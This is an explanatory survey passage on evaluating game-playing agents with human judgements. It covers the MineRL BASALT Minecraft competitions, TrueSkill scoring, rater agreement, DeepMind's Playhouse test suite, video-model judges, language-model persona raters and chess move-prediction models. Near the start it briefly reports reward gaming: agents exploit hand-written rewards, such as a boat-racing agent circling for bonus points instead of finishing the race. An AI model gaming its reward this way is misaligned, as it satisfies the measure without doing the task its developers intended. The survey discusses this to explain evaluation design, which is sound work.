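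A program could check a house for walls and a roof, but style is much harder to check because it varies with the landscape and the organisers preferred slight deviations to an exact copy. A program that rewarded similarity to the neighbouring houses would give an exact copy the top score. The organisers' examples of harm include taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses and attacking villagers, but no list could cover every kind of harm. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain that they deliberately chose concepts that are hard to specify, because agents often exploit hand-written rewards. They cite a boat-racing agent that kept circling to collect bonus points and never finished the race.

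Behavioural metrics are easy to compute for these tasks but just as easy to satisfy. People building a house click the right mouse button about 180 times, mostly to place blocks. An agent that hardly clicks has surely failed, but one that scatters 180 blocks over a field would match the human figure. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, which presents the recordings and ratings from the 2022 competition, suggest using such counts to monitor training and warn against making them the goal. (Milani also led the second navigation study.)

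One team, NotYourRL, which came third in 2021, tried to learn a reward from pairs of clips. It labelled the pairs by rule: a human clip always beat an agent's, an agent's beat a random program's, and later clips beat earlier ones. The reward model predicted more than 80% of the preferred clips in every task, but training on it brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out of its submission. As with ALIGN-GAP, most of the labels were based on who was playing rather than on anyone's preferences.

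### What the raters saw and answered

In 2022, each rater watched two recordings side by side, both from the same starting point in the same world. The web page also showed the task description and linked to examples of good performances. The rater first answered factual questions, such as whether each player had created a waterfall, and then compared the players by choosing "left", "right", "draw" or "N/A". For the waterfall, the rater compared them on efficiency of movement, location, quality of the picture and human-likeness. The house task had seven comparisons, including which house better matched the village and which looked better. Finally, the rater chose the better player overall, or declared a draw, and justified the choice in at least 100 characters.

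Answering the specific questions first may have influenced raters' overall verdicts. The organisers told raters that these questions could help them decide, and the pen task had six factual ones about the fence, the gate, the animals and the position. A rater who had just answered them would probably favour the player who met more of the criteria. The "better overall" verdicts therefore partly reflect what the organisers thought made a good pen.

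Raters had two recordings to watch for each answer and took about five minutes, or a little over six for the house task. Human demonstrations of the house task averaged six and a half minutes each, so some raters probably skipped through the long recordings, though many agents' recordings may have been shorter.

### Recruiting and checking the raters

In 2021, hired contractors made thousands of comparisons, work for which Shah and colleagues thank eight people. The organisers of the next competition used Amazon Mechanical Turk. They admitted only workers with more than 10,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate above 99% (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*). Workers also had to pass a quiz on Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player. The pass mark was 65% of the tick-boxes, which is not demanding, since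 random guessing would get about half of them right on average.

The organisers then read the justifications and removed 417 answers (12%) for faults such as duplicate or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers. Including answers to the specific questions, the dataset holds 27,905 judgements. The organisers found the compulsory justifications very helpful for spotting poor answers and recommend them for future competitions. However, this check can miss workers who misunderstand the task, because they can still write a sensible justification.

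Collecting the comparisons cost $14,849, or $4.87 per usable comparison. Christiano and colleagues had paid less than one cent per comparison, but for clips of one or two seconds. The BASALT organisers paid $3.75 per answer because they expected each to take 15 minutes. The workers were three times as fast, so they earned about $44 an hour instead of the planned $15.

### How TrueSkill updates a score

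The organisers turned the verdicts into scores with TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players of similar skill on Xbox Live. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* represents each player's skill by a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which expresses the uncertainty about that skill. On Xbox Live, a newcomer starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33. A player's performance varies around their skill from match to match, with a standard deviation β of 4.17, and the better performance wins. In BASALT, the "players" are agents, and a match is one rater's comparison of two recordings.

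Suppose A beats B. Leaving draws aside, the update begins with two quantities:

c = √(2β² + σ(A)² + σ(B)²) and t = (μ(A) − μ(B)) / c.

Here c combines the uncertainty about both skills with the luck of the match, and t shows how strongly the system had expected A to win. The means then change as follows:

new μ(A) = μ(A) + v × σ(A)² / c

new μ(B) = μ(B) − v × σ(B)² / c.

The factor v is the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by the area to the left of t. It is large when the result is a surprise. Each uncertainty also shrinks:

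new σ² = σ² × (1 − w × σ² / c²), where w = v(v + t).

For two new agents, c is 13.18, t is 0, v is 0.80 and w is 0.64. The winner gains 69.4 / 13.18 × 0.80, or 4.2 points. The table also shows a new agent beating an established one:

| Agent | Result | Mean before | Uncertainty before | Mean after | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | beats a new agent | 25.0 | 8.3 | 29.2 | 7.2 |
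| New | loses to a new agent | 25.0 | 8.3 | 20.8 | 7.2 |
| New | beats an established agent | 25.0 | 8.3 | 32.5 | 6.1 |
| Established | loses to a new agent | 30.0 | 2.0 | 29.6 | 2.0 |

The established agent's rating barely changes because it already rests on plenty of evidence. TrueSkill treats a draw as a sign that the two performances were within a set margin, so a draw moves the agents' mean skill estimates closer together.

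The organisers also used the uncertainties to choose each new pair of agents, so that the next answer would be as informative as possible. At the end, they put the means for each task on a common scale by subtracting the average of all agents and dividing by the standard deviation between agents, or by 1 if the standard deviation was less than 1. An agent's final score is its average over the four tasks.

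### What a single ranking hides

TrueSkill, like Bradley–Terry, places every agent on one line. The players on the slippery level showed how a group with different tastes can have preferences that form a cycle, but one rater with several criteria can produce a cycle too. Suppose she compares three houses:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | A | B | C |
| Care for the village | B | C | A |
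| Tidiness | C | A | B |

If she always chooses the house that is better on more criteria, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. TrueSkill would give the three houses nearly equal means, and more answers would only shrink the uncertainties.

Raters who weigh the criteria differently cause a similar problem. The BEDD organisers expect an agent that acts at random to do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village, so a rater who cared mostly about the villagers could reasonably prefer an agent that builds nothing. An overall score can also conceal weaknesses. The agent from GoUp, the winning team of 2022, had by far the best waterfall score, and it created waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players'. But raters marked it down on everything else, including the location and the picture, which are the parts of the task that call for taste.

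A draw is also ambiguous. BASALT raters could not answer "both are bad" in their overall verdict, so a pair of good houses and a pair of empty plots would each count as a draw. *RAT* (2024), in which people compare texts by language models, gave raters that option but counted it as a tie.

Averaging scores across tasks adds another arbitrary weighting. KAIROS won in 2021 with a score of 2.81 on the waterfall task, but was slightly below average at finding caves and building houses. Without the waterfall task, it would have come fourth. In 2022, second and third place would have been swapped without the FindCave task.

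### How far the agents were from human players

| Task in 2022 | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | Voggite | Imitation baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| AnimalPen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
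| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

GoUp finished closer to the organisers' imitation baseline than to the weaker of the two humans. Its agent combined trained image recognition with hand-written scripts, including fixed action sequences for building pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam's agent searched the human recordings for the situation most like its own and copied what the person had done. It was better than GoUp's at finding caves and came second among the teams on both village tasks, though it was far behind GoUp's at building houses.

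The two humans were experts and members of the organising team, so they knew exactly what the tasks required. Ordinary players might have scored lower, but the table doesn't show by how much. Readers also can't convert the gaps between scores into winning percentages, because the organisers published the scores without the standard deviations they had divided by.

### Human-likeness and success

In 2021, raters also compared the agents on human-likeness alone, for a separate prize. KAIROS won this too, although its agent used hand-written rules to switch between learned and hand-designed routines. Ten teams took part, so the same team would win both prizes one time in ten even if the two qualities were unrelated. Shah and colleagues name only the winner and give no human-likeness scores for the others.

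In 2022, each rater judged human-likeness in a pair of recordings immediately before giving an overall verdict on the same pair. Milani and colleagues report in BEDD that no machine-learning agent did better than the humans on human-likeness or any other criterion. They do not report how strongly the two verdicts correlated, though anyone could calculate the correlation from the published data.

A strong correlation between skill and human-likeness would be difficult to interpret. One rater wrote that the losing player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot", and may have taken the failure itself as the sign of a machine. The two human players can't show whether raters were responding to skill or to humanlike behaviour, because they were both human and very good at the tasks. A human beginner who fails would be a better test, as would a script that succeeds mechanically. GoUp's house-builder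 is close to such a script, so its human-likeness in the house task would be more informative than a correlation across all agents.

### Agreement between raters and stability of the rankings

None of the three papers by the organisers reports how much the raters agreed. The design of the 2022 study also makes agreement hard to calculate afterwards. With 17 agents and about ten starting points, each task had about 1,360 possible pairs of recordings, but raters made only 682 to 914 comparisons per task. Few pairs can have been judged by several raters unless the software repeatedly selected the same ones.

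The ranking gives some indirect evidence that the raters weren't guessing. Among the 15 agents in the published table, the humans took the first two places in all four tasks and the random agent came last in all four. It is little evidence of whether raters agree on similar agents, which a competition needs because many entries score close together. Eight of the 11 teams in the table have averages between −0.15 and −0.38.

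Draws made up 80% of answers in 2021, but in 2022 they ranged from 28% (FindCave) to 44% (AnimalPen and House). Milani and colleagues welcome the drop but concede that the switch from contractors to Mechanical Turk may explain it. With 80% draws and the other answers split evenly, two raters would agree 66% of the time by chance.

The 2021 results allow a rough check of how stable the rankings are. Shah and colleagues give the typical uncertainty of an agent's score on one task as about 0.7. In the house task, all the scores lie between −0.12 and 0.18. That range is less than half the uncertainty, so the order is practically meaningless. Across the four tasks, the difference between two teams' averages has an uncertainty of up to 0.5 if the errors are independent. The top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the organisers accept that a second evaluation might have put them in a different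 order. They see a large difference between these three and the other teams, but the fourth team scored 0.05, and its gap to third is only about as large as the uncertainty.

Even these uncertainties are probably too small. TrueSkill treats every answer as independent, but in 2022 about ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, and the busiest gave 10% of the total. If one of them had an unusual idea of a good house, it would affect many comparisons in the same way. More answers about the same recordings also can't show how an agent would do from other starting points. The navigation study's six pairs of clips had the same limit.

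### TrueSkill, Elo and scoring agents individually

In BEDD, Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill to Elo because it can handle comparisons of more than two agents at once and gives an uncertainty for every score. They reject scoring each agent on its own because they see no good way to mark a half-finished task or keep marks consistent across agents.

Some of TrueSkill's advantages over Elo matter little for BASALT. Raters saw two recordings at a time, so the organisers didn't need its ability to compare more than two competitors at once. Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty of other scores by resampling, as in the navigation study. In one-on-one Halo 2 matches, Herbrich and colleagues found that TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner in 32.4% of games and Elo in 33.2%. TrueSkill processes results one by one because people's skills change, but a submitted agent stays the same, so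 a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the answers together would work just as well. TrueSkill mainly helped the organisers by giving them a running estimate of where they needed more answers.

Shah and colleagues point out that scores from comparisons have no meaning outside the group of agents compared, so they are hard to compare between years. KAIROS scored 0.67 in 2021 and −0.36 with a different method in 2022, but these figures don't show which of its agents was better. With individual scoring, the share of raters who answered yes to "Did this player create a waterfall?" could be compared between years, provided the starting points and the raters' standards stayed the same.

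The organisers list other faults. The public leaderboard in 2021 had too few ratings, and its order was completely different from the final one, so teams had poor guidance while they worked. Judging took longer than planned and ended about a week before the results were due to be presented, and Shah and colleagues recommend allowing three months for it. The 2022 organisers add that raters reward results however a team achieves them. They had wanted to encourage learning from human feedback, but scripts won. They gave separate prizes for interesting research, including one to KAIROS despite its low score.

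### Later agents on the same tasks

The latest results come from *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In their system, Mirror, a video model trained on human play generates a short video of what should happen next, and a second model learns by trial and error which keys and mouse movements will produce what the video shows. The researchers tested Mirror from the 11 starting points of the 2022 competition but replaced the raters with objective criteria. An agent succeeds at FindCave if it enters a cave or ravine, and at MakeWaterfall if it places the water and ends the game facing the waterfall.

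| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | AnimalPen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, trained without recorded human actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, trained with them | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Learned agents are now close to people at finding caves, though the difference between 82% and 91% is a single run out of 11. They still fail at both village tasks. Ryu and colleagues believe Mirror is the first agent to make waterfalls through learned behaviour alone. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, reports that his 2022 entry, Voggite, created a waterfall in many of its runs, but Voggite relied partly on hand-coded triggers.

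Objective criteria make such results comparable over time but leave out what made the tasks hard to specify. GoUp's scripts built a house in 91% of runs, almost as often as people did, yet the 2022 raters scored its houses more than a point below the humans'. UniTeam and an imitation agent failed every house-building run under the objective criteria, but the raters, who could give credit for a good attempt, had put UniTeam well above the imitation baseline and the random agent.

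*MineExplorer* (2026) directly compares objective criteria with human ratings on other Minecraft tasks. Annotators used a five-point scale to rate recordings of an agent run by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The average rating was close to 4 when the agent had passed every automatic milestone and below 3 when it had passed none, so the milestones separate success from failure on average. Most BASALT comparisons were between two agents that had both partly failed, and for those the milestones would also need to track how people rate partly successful runs.

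## Replacing live evaluators with replays and video judges

Raters spent about five minutes on each BASALT comparison, and live evaluation is even slower because a person has to play with the agent in real time. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested how well faster measures can replace live evaluation. They used the Playhouse, a game environment that simulates a house full of furniture and movable objects. A setter gives instructions such as "take the ball from the shelf" or asks questions, and a solver carries out the instructions or answers the questions. The researchers trained a series of agents to play the solver by imitating recordings of human pairs.

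In the live evaluation, people played the setter in five-minute episodes and judged the agent's success. Each agent took part in about 2,200 episodes, or more than 180 hours of play. The researchers consider this the closest measure of what they want, but it is expensive. People also gave somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents, which inflates those agents' scores.

### Held-out predictions and scripted tasks

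Of the substitutes for live evaluators, held-out loss takes the least effort. It measures how well the agent predicts people's actions in recordings kept out of training, and a program calculates it from the log probability the agent gave each action. However, it counts every step equally, even though most steps in the Playhouse involve no important action and the grasp that decides the outcome may happen only once.

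Suppose an episode has 999 idle steps and one grasp. Agent P gives each idle step a probability of 0.99 and the grasp 0.01, so its log probabilities add up to −14.6. Agent Q gives the idle steps 0.98 and the grasp 0.90, for a total of −20.3. Agent P has the better held-out loss, although it would almost never pick anything up at the right moment.

Scripted tasks test behaviour directly, using a program that issues an instruction, such as to put one object next to another, and checks the result by rule. The rules are hard to write, as they are for BASALT's tasks. Researchers have to decide how high an object must rise to count as lifted, and a program can't easily mark an answer to "what are you looking at right now".

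### The Standardised Test Suite

Abramson and colleagues proposed a third substitute, the Standardised Test Suite, which keeps human judgement but removes the live partner. They chose 160 scenarios from recordings of human pairs, ten in each of 16 categories. Each test begins with a replay in which the software makes the agent repeat the human solver's actions. At a set point, for instance just after the instruction, the agent takes over and acts for a fixed time. Running each scenario ten times gives 1,600 recordings. Raters watch the recordings and mark the first moment of success or failure. The agent's score is its share of successes.

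The researchers compared all three substitutes with live evaluation. The published p-values imply that the comparison included about 19 agents, so the intervals below are approximations based on that number.

| Measure | Spearman correlation with live evaluation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of held-out human actions | 0.46 | 0 to 0.76 |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.85 |
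| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | 0.55 to 0.93 |

The suite did best, but with so few agents its lead over scripted tasks could partly be luck. The agents also differed widely in quality, since one could not see and another was trained on a sixteenth of the data. According to Abramson and colleagues, the two automatic measures help identify particularly bad agents but become too noisy above a certain level of competence.

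*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a follow-up by the same team, gives better evidence against relying on scripted tasks. Agents trained directly on the rewards from six scripted tasks did well on those tasks but poorly when people judged them on 162 scenarios drawn from human–agent play. An agent trained on human feedback improved on the scripted tasks, the new scenarios and live evaluation. It succeeded in 89% of live interactions, or 93% of the human rate. Scripted tasks were therefore a usable check for agents that had not been trained on them.

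The suite takes less than a sixth as much human time as live evaluation, mainly because raters can skip through a recording. However, on reference episodes with known answers, the raters' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) was close to 90%. If they misjudge 10% of successes and 10% of failures for every agent, a true success rate of s becomes a score of 0.1 + 0.8s. A 10-point gap between two agents then shrinks to 8 points, but the agents' ranking stays the same.

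Human players averaged only about 73% on the suite, although experts came close to 100%. The researchers reviewed 100 of the failures and attributed 59 to the players and 41 to the rating. In 25 of the 59, the player had not attempted the task. Some raters had failed players for minor offences, such as typing an unnecessary message. The average human score is therefore a fairly low standard for an agent to match.

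After the agent takes over, the setter does nothing. An earlier version, in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), replayed the setter's recorded actions, but these may make no sense once the agent acts differently from the human solver. With an idle setter, the suite can't test whether the agent asks a sensible question and uses the answer, or hands over an object at the right moment. Such behaviour is a large part of what a live partner would notice. The team's largest agent also ran too slowly for live play, so nobody could compare its suite score with a live one.

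The suite and the live evaluation both measure whether the agent did what people asked. The correlation of 0.81 is good evidence that recordings can replace live judgements of success. Neither method measures whether people enjoyed the agent's company.

### How a video judge works

A video judge is a vision-language model that scores recorded gameplay in place of a human rater. Abramson and colleagues explored models trained to predict their raters' verdicts. Many newer judges are instead general-purpose models that receive frames from the recording and a written rubric.

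Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, built such a judge for PlaySuite, a collection of 5,734 small independent games on which they tested 14 models as players. The games have no common scoring system. The judge is Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, which receives one frame per second of play and a description of the game. The prompt tells it not to rate quality or skill, but to report whether certain events are visible and when. A fixed rule then assigns the highest level whose condition holds:

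| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Completed (4) | A victory or completion screen appears |
| Substantial (3) | The player completes an objective, or both reaches a new area and raises the score |
| Partial (2) | The player reaches a new area or raises the score |
| Minimal (1) | The game responds to the player, with at least two distinct interactions |
| None (0) | None of the above |

Splitting the work this way makes the verdict easy to audit, because a person can check the reported moment. But a single mistake by the model, such as taking a "game over" screen for a victory, can send a run straight to Completed, because the upper levels don't require the lower ones.

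To validate the judge, six annotators independently rated 60 recordings without knowing which model was playing. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.624 among the six, and 0.605 with the judge as a seventh rater. This small drop understates the judge's disagreement with the annotators, because the judge belongs to only six of the 21 pairs that seven raters form. If the disagreement expected by chance stays about the same, an alpha of 0.605 over all pairs implies only about 0.56 for the pairs that include the judge. A judge whose answers were unrelated to the videos would still have left alpha at about 0.45. The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, therefore seems to be a slightly worse rater than a typical annotator, and the annotators' own agreement is below 0.667, the minimum under the stricter convention.

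The researchers tried three other models on the same recordings:

| Judge | Agreement with people on events | Within one level of people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.4% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.9% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 77.9% | 81.2% |

Pairs of annotators were within one level of each other 93.0% of the time, but agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a five-level scale when most play is poor. On the main set of games, without a memory of earlier moves, no model reached Partial progress or better in more than 19.5% of its runs. If the 60 recordings were similar, a judge that always answered "Minimal" would be within one level on more than 80% of them, missing only those at Substantial or Completed. The last two judges may do no better than that. The largest of the four judges was also the worst at assigning levels, so a study that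 switches to another model, even a bigger one, has to validate the new model.

PlaySuite's judge scores progress rather than style. The model counts deaths and records whether the player seems stuck, but the scoring rule uses neither, so a careful player and one who died five times both get a 4 for finishing. One frame per second would also be too coarse for judging human-likeness, because an agent could swing the camera away and back between two frames undetected.

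The 2025 version of *MCU*, a Minecraft benchmark by Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), measures creativity, a quality closer to style, as well as task progress, use of materials and recognition of errors. GPT-4o first writes criteria for each task, then scores sampled frames on these and two other dimensions. The scores were worse when the researchers left out the task-specific criteria. Zheng and colleagues report 91.5% alignment with human ratings, and say that labelling 30 samples this way was 8.1 times more cost-effective than using people. But one overall percentage doesn't show whether GPT-4o judges creativity as reliably as task completion, and it is hard to interpret without the agreement expected by chance.

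Researchers could validate a video judge of human-likeness on paired clips like those from the navigation studies, with several people's answers for each pair. Some pairs should show two agents, because human-likeness classifiers identified humans well but failed at comparing agents with each other.

### Ranking agents and judging single clips

A judge can agree with people about which agents are better without agreeing about particular clips, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose that people and two video judges each mark ten clips from three agents as successes or failures:

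| | People | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, successes | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Agent B, successes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent C, successes | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Same verdict as people | | 14 of 30 clips | 26 of 30 clips |
| Rank correlation with people | | 1 | −1 |

Judge X ranks the agents in the same order as people do, although it agrees with them on fewer clips than random guessing would. Judge Y agrees with people on 87% of clips, with a kappa of 0.73, but reverses the ranking because all its errors favour agent C over agent A. It fails two of A's successes and passes two of C's failures.

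Someone choosing between two versions of an agent, or publishing a leaderboard, needs a correct ranking. Agreement on single clips matters when each verdict has its own consequences. Judge X would therefore be useless for providing a reward in training, selecting recordings to learn from or finding clips in which an agent harmed a villager.

The two kinds of agreement are connected, because errors that affect all agents equally cancel out over many clips. A judge that judges 70% of clips correctly, whichever agent is playing and whether or not it succeeds, shrinks a true gap of 20 points between agents to 8. Detecting that gap takes roughly six times as many clips as it would with a perfect judge, but adding clips would not correct a bias like Judge Y's.

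*State World Models* (2026) reports how well a judge agrees with humans on individual clips and on system rankings. The judge checks clips of generated games against written rules. On 102 clips, it matched the human majority 91.2% of the time on one question and 86.3% on the other, with a kappa of 0.72 for both. Its rankings of the systems correlated with the human rankings at 0.94 and 1.00. *GameAnything* (2026) rates games built by AI models. Its judge's scores for 40 submissions were off by 8.8 points out of 100 on average, but the judge ranked the six models in the same order as two annotators did. Judges from three other model families each reached a rank correlation of 0.94, which means that each swapped one pair of adjacent models.

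A video judge's errors matter more when developers rely on it to find individual bugs. *SWE-Game* (2026) compared a video judge with automatic tests that run the game, using 1,200 statements about 100 games that people had marked as correct or defective. The tests reached a balanced accuracy of 93% and the video judge 78%. The judge missed about a quarter of the defects.

A judge's ranking can also be nearly right while its scores are much too high. *WMEval* (2026) had three human raters and a video judge score five sources of simulated worlds for consistency with a description. The rank correlation between the judge and the raters was 0.90, but the judge gave one source 0.73 and the raters gave it 0.51. With a pass mark of 0.7, the judge would have passed all five sources and the raters only three. *WMEval* avoids this problem by using the judge's scores only to compare models.

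Two rankings can correlate strongly and still disagree about which agent is best. Varghese and colleagues drew random samples of games from PlaySuite and compared each sample's ranking of the 14 models with the ranking from the full set. With 50 games, the median correlation was 0.85, but the top model in the full set came first in only 49% of samples. With 2,000 games, the median correlation was 0.99 and that model came first in 87.5% of samples. The correlation of 0.81 for DeepMind's suite therefore supports its broad ordering of agents, but not its choice between two similar ones.

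### Language-model personas as raters

A language model can also rate games while following a written description of a player, called a persona. This might help estimate what different kinds of people like. *PREFER* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models play 91 card games against opponents that moved at random. The five models and five personas, with names such as Thrill Seeker, System Purist and Social Lubricator, then rated written records of the play without being told who had played.

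The researchers tested whether a model whose game ratings resemble a persona's also plays in a way that persona rates highly. For each of the 25 model-persona pairs, they measured resemblance by the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the persona's, relative to the model's average correlation with all personas. Endorsement was the persona's rating of the model's play, adjusted for how highly all personas rated that model and how highly that persona rated all models. Suppose the overall average rating is 5, the Thrill Seeker's average is 6 and the model's average across personas is 5. The Thrill Seeker would then be expected to give the model 6, so an actual rating of 7 counts as an endorsement of +1.

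Resemblance and endorsement had almost no correlation (0.046). A developer picking a model as a player for thrill-seekers would therefore need ratings of its play, rather than evidence that its ratings resemble the Thrill Seeker's. But the estimate is imprecise. Even if the 25 pairings were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.36 to 0.43, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

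The models ranked the 91 games fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.85, but they could differ sharply over a single playthrough. When one player won a game of Authors 13–0, GLM rated the experience 7 for its smooth progress, while Qwen rated it 2 for its lack of challenge and uncertainty. A person might have either reaction. But pooling the five models would not cover all tastes evenly, because each model resembled the Social Lubricator less than any other persona.

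Chai and colleagues also used the personas to revise games. The personas' ratings then rose by an average of 0.41 points on a ten-point scale. Ratings rose for 39 of the 150 combinations of game and persona, stayed the same for 107 and fell for four. As with ALIGN-GAP's simulated players, all the personas and raters were language models, so the experiment doesn't show that any person would enjoy the revised games more.

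*Movie2Game-Bench* (2026) compares model playtesters with people, using games adapted from films. The models' total scores correlated with the human scores at 0.60. On single questions, the average model answer, rounded to the nearest level, matched the human answer 52.8% of the time and was within one level 87.5% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.44. The models also scored gameplay systems higher, averaging 42.6 points compared with 33.6 from people. Only one person rated each game, so some of the disagreement may come from that person's inconsistency.

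These results make model personas reasonable for early tests, such as finding a rule that several personas react badly to before a studio tests the game with people. Unlike a hand-written reward, a persona can react to an event that nobody listed in advance. But the model reacts to a description of play, and reading that a player drew cards for ten turns is different from sitting through those turns. Personas also can't show how common a taste is among players, because the researcher decides how many personas are thrill-seekers.

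We also don't know whether the near-zero correlation in *PREFER* would hold for people. Researchers could test this by asking people to play the same card games, rate the games and rate recordings of each other's play. In the same study, they could check the personas by recruiting people who fit each description. If the personas are accurate, the Thrill Seeker's ratings should agree better with thrill-seeking players' ratings than with other players' ratings.

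## Chess: predicting human moves and seeming human to opponents

Chess gives the cleanest behavioural metric of human-likeness because people's moves have been recorded exactly and in huge numbers. By 2020, people had played over a billion games on the website Lichess, which publishes the moves and each player's rating (a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly three games in four). The rules allow only a limited number of moves in any position, so a program can check whether an agent chose the same move as a person. In games where a character crosses a map, the possible routes are countless and differ only slightly, so researchers have to decide how to measure the distance between them.

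### Maia and move-matching accuracy

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used these games to train Maia, a neural network that predicts the move a person will play instead of looking for the best one. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from the 1100s to the 1900s. The average rating on Lichess was 1525.

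They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. They tested the models on about 500,000 positions per band. They left out each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left.

Chess websites usually make a computer opponent beatable by limiting how far ahead it looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, limited in this way. These versions chose the same move as the human 33% to 41% of the time, and the stronger ones predicted even fairly weak players' moves better. An engine can therefore lose as often as a beginner without playing like one. Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46% of human moves. Maia's versions, which each learned from players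 of a particular level, matched 46% to 53% and were most accurate for players close to that level.

Later models have raised these figures. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained Allie, which treats a game as a language model treats a text, with moves in place of words. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3 and compared it with the others on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player typically has three to five minutes for all their moves:

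| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

The size of a model's lead depends on the test. On the positions used for the original Maia, Maia-2 scored 53.3% and the best single version of Maia scored 51.4%. On the blitz positions, Maia-2 led by only 0.4 percentage points, perhaps because it was trained on slower games. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) claims state-of-the-art accuracy for a model that matched 55.2% of moves in rapid games, which last longer than blitz, but this figure is not comparable with Maia-3's 57.1%.

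### The best predictor and the closest match

Suppose that in one position 60% of people capture a pawn and 40% retreat. A model that always captures matches a person's move 60% of the time. A model that makes each move as often as people do behaves more like them, but it matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. One randomly chosen person would also match another only 52% of the time, so the model that always captures scores higher than a real person would, even though it never retreats.

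Log-likelihood avoids this problem. It is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the move the person played, and values closer to zero are better. Here are three models of the same position:

| Probability the model gives to capturing | Accuracy of its most probable move | Matches if it plays by sampling | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 60% | 50.2% | −0.69 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 52.0% | −0.67 |
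| 0.99 | 60% | 59.8% | −1.85 |

All three models have the same move-matching accuracy because each gives capturing the highest probability. Log-likelihood is best for the model whose probabilities match what people do. A similar measure was a poor guide in the Playhouse experiments because most time steps involved no important action, whereas in chess every move is a decision, although some are easy.

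Tang and colleagues report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the log-likelihood. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves. Maia-2 had an average perplexity of 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best version of Maia.

The accuracy published for a model may not describe how the bot plays online. Allie's 55.7% is how often the model's most probable move matched the human's, but the basic version that people played against picked moves at random according to the model's probabilities. If those probabilities are right, that version matches human moves less than 55.7% of the time, yet its overall play is more humanlike than if it always chose the most probable move.

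Sampling can still produce behaviour that no person would show. Suppose the same 60/40 choice between capturing and retreating comes up twice in a game, and each person makes the same choice both times. A model that is given only the current position and samples independently each time would capture once and retreat once in 48% of games. A model that also uses the first choice could predict the second perfectly, which would improve the log-likelihood from −0.67 to −0.34 per move. One of Allie's opponents complained of moves with no clear plan, although Allie does take the earlier moves into account.

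### Where the ceiling lies

In the 60/40 position, no model can score above 60% unless it knows more about the player or the game. Over a whole test, the ceiling is the average share of people who choose the most popular move. If everybody played the same move in half the positions and split 60/40 in the rest, the ceiling would be 80%. The real ceiling is unknown, but Tang and colleagues believe it is far below 100%, since even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

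Monroe and colleagues suspect that move prediction for weak and average players has nearly reached its limit, at around 50% accuracy. Their larger models improved predictions much less for these players than for very strong ones, for whom Maia-3 gained up to five points over earlier models without search. The researchers suggest that weak players choose moves inconsistently, while strong players are more consistent but have reasons that are harder to model.

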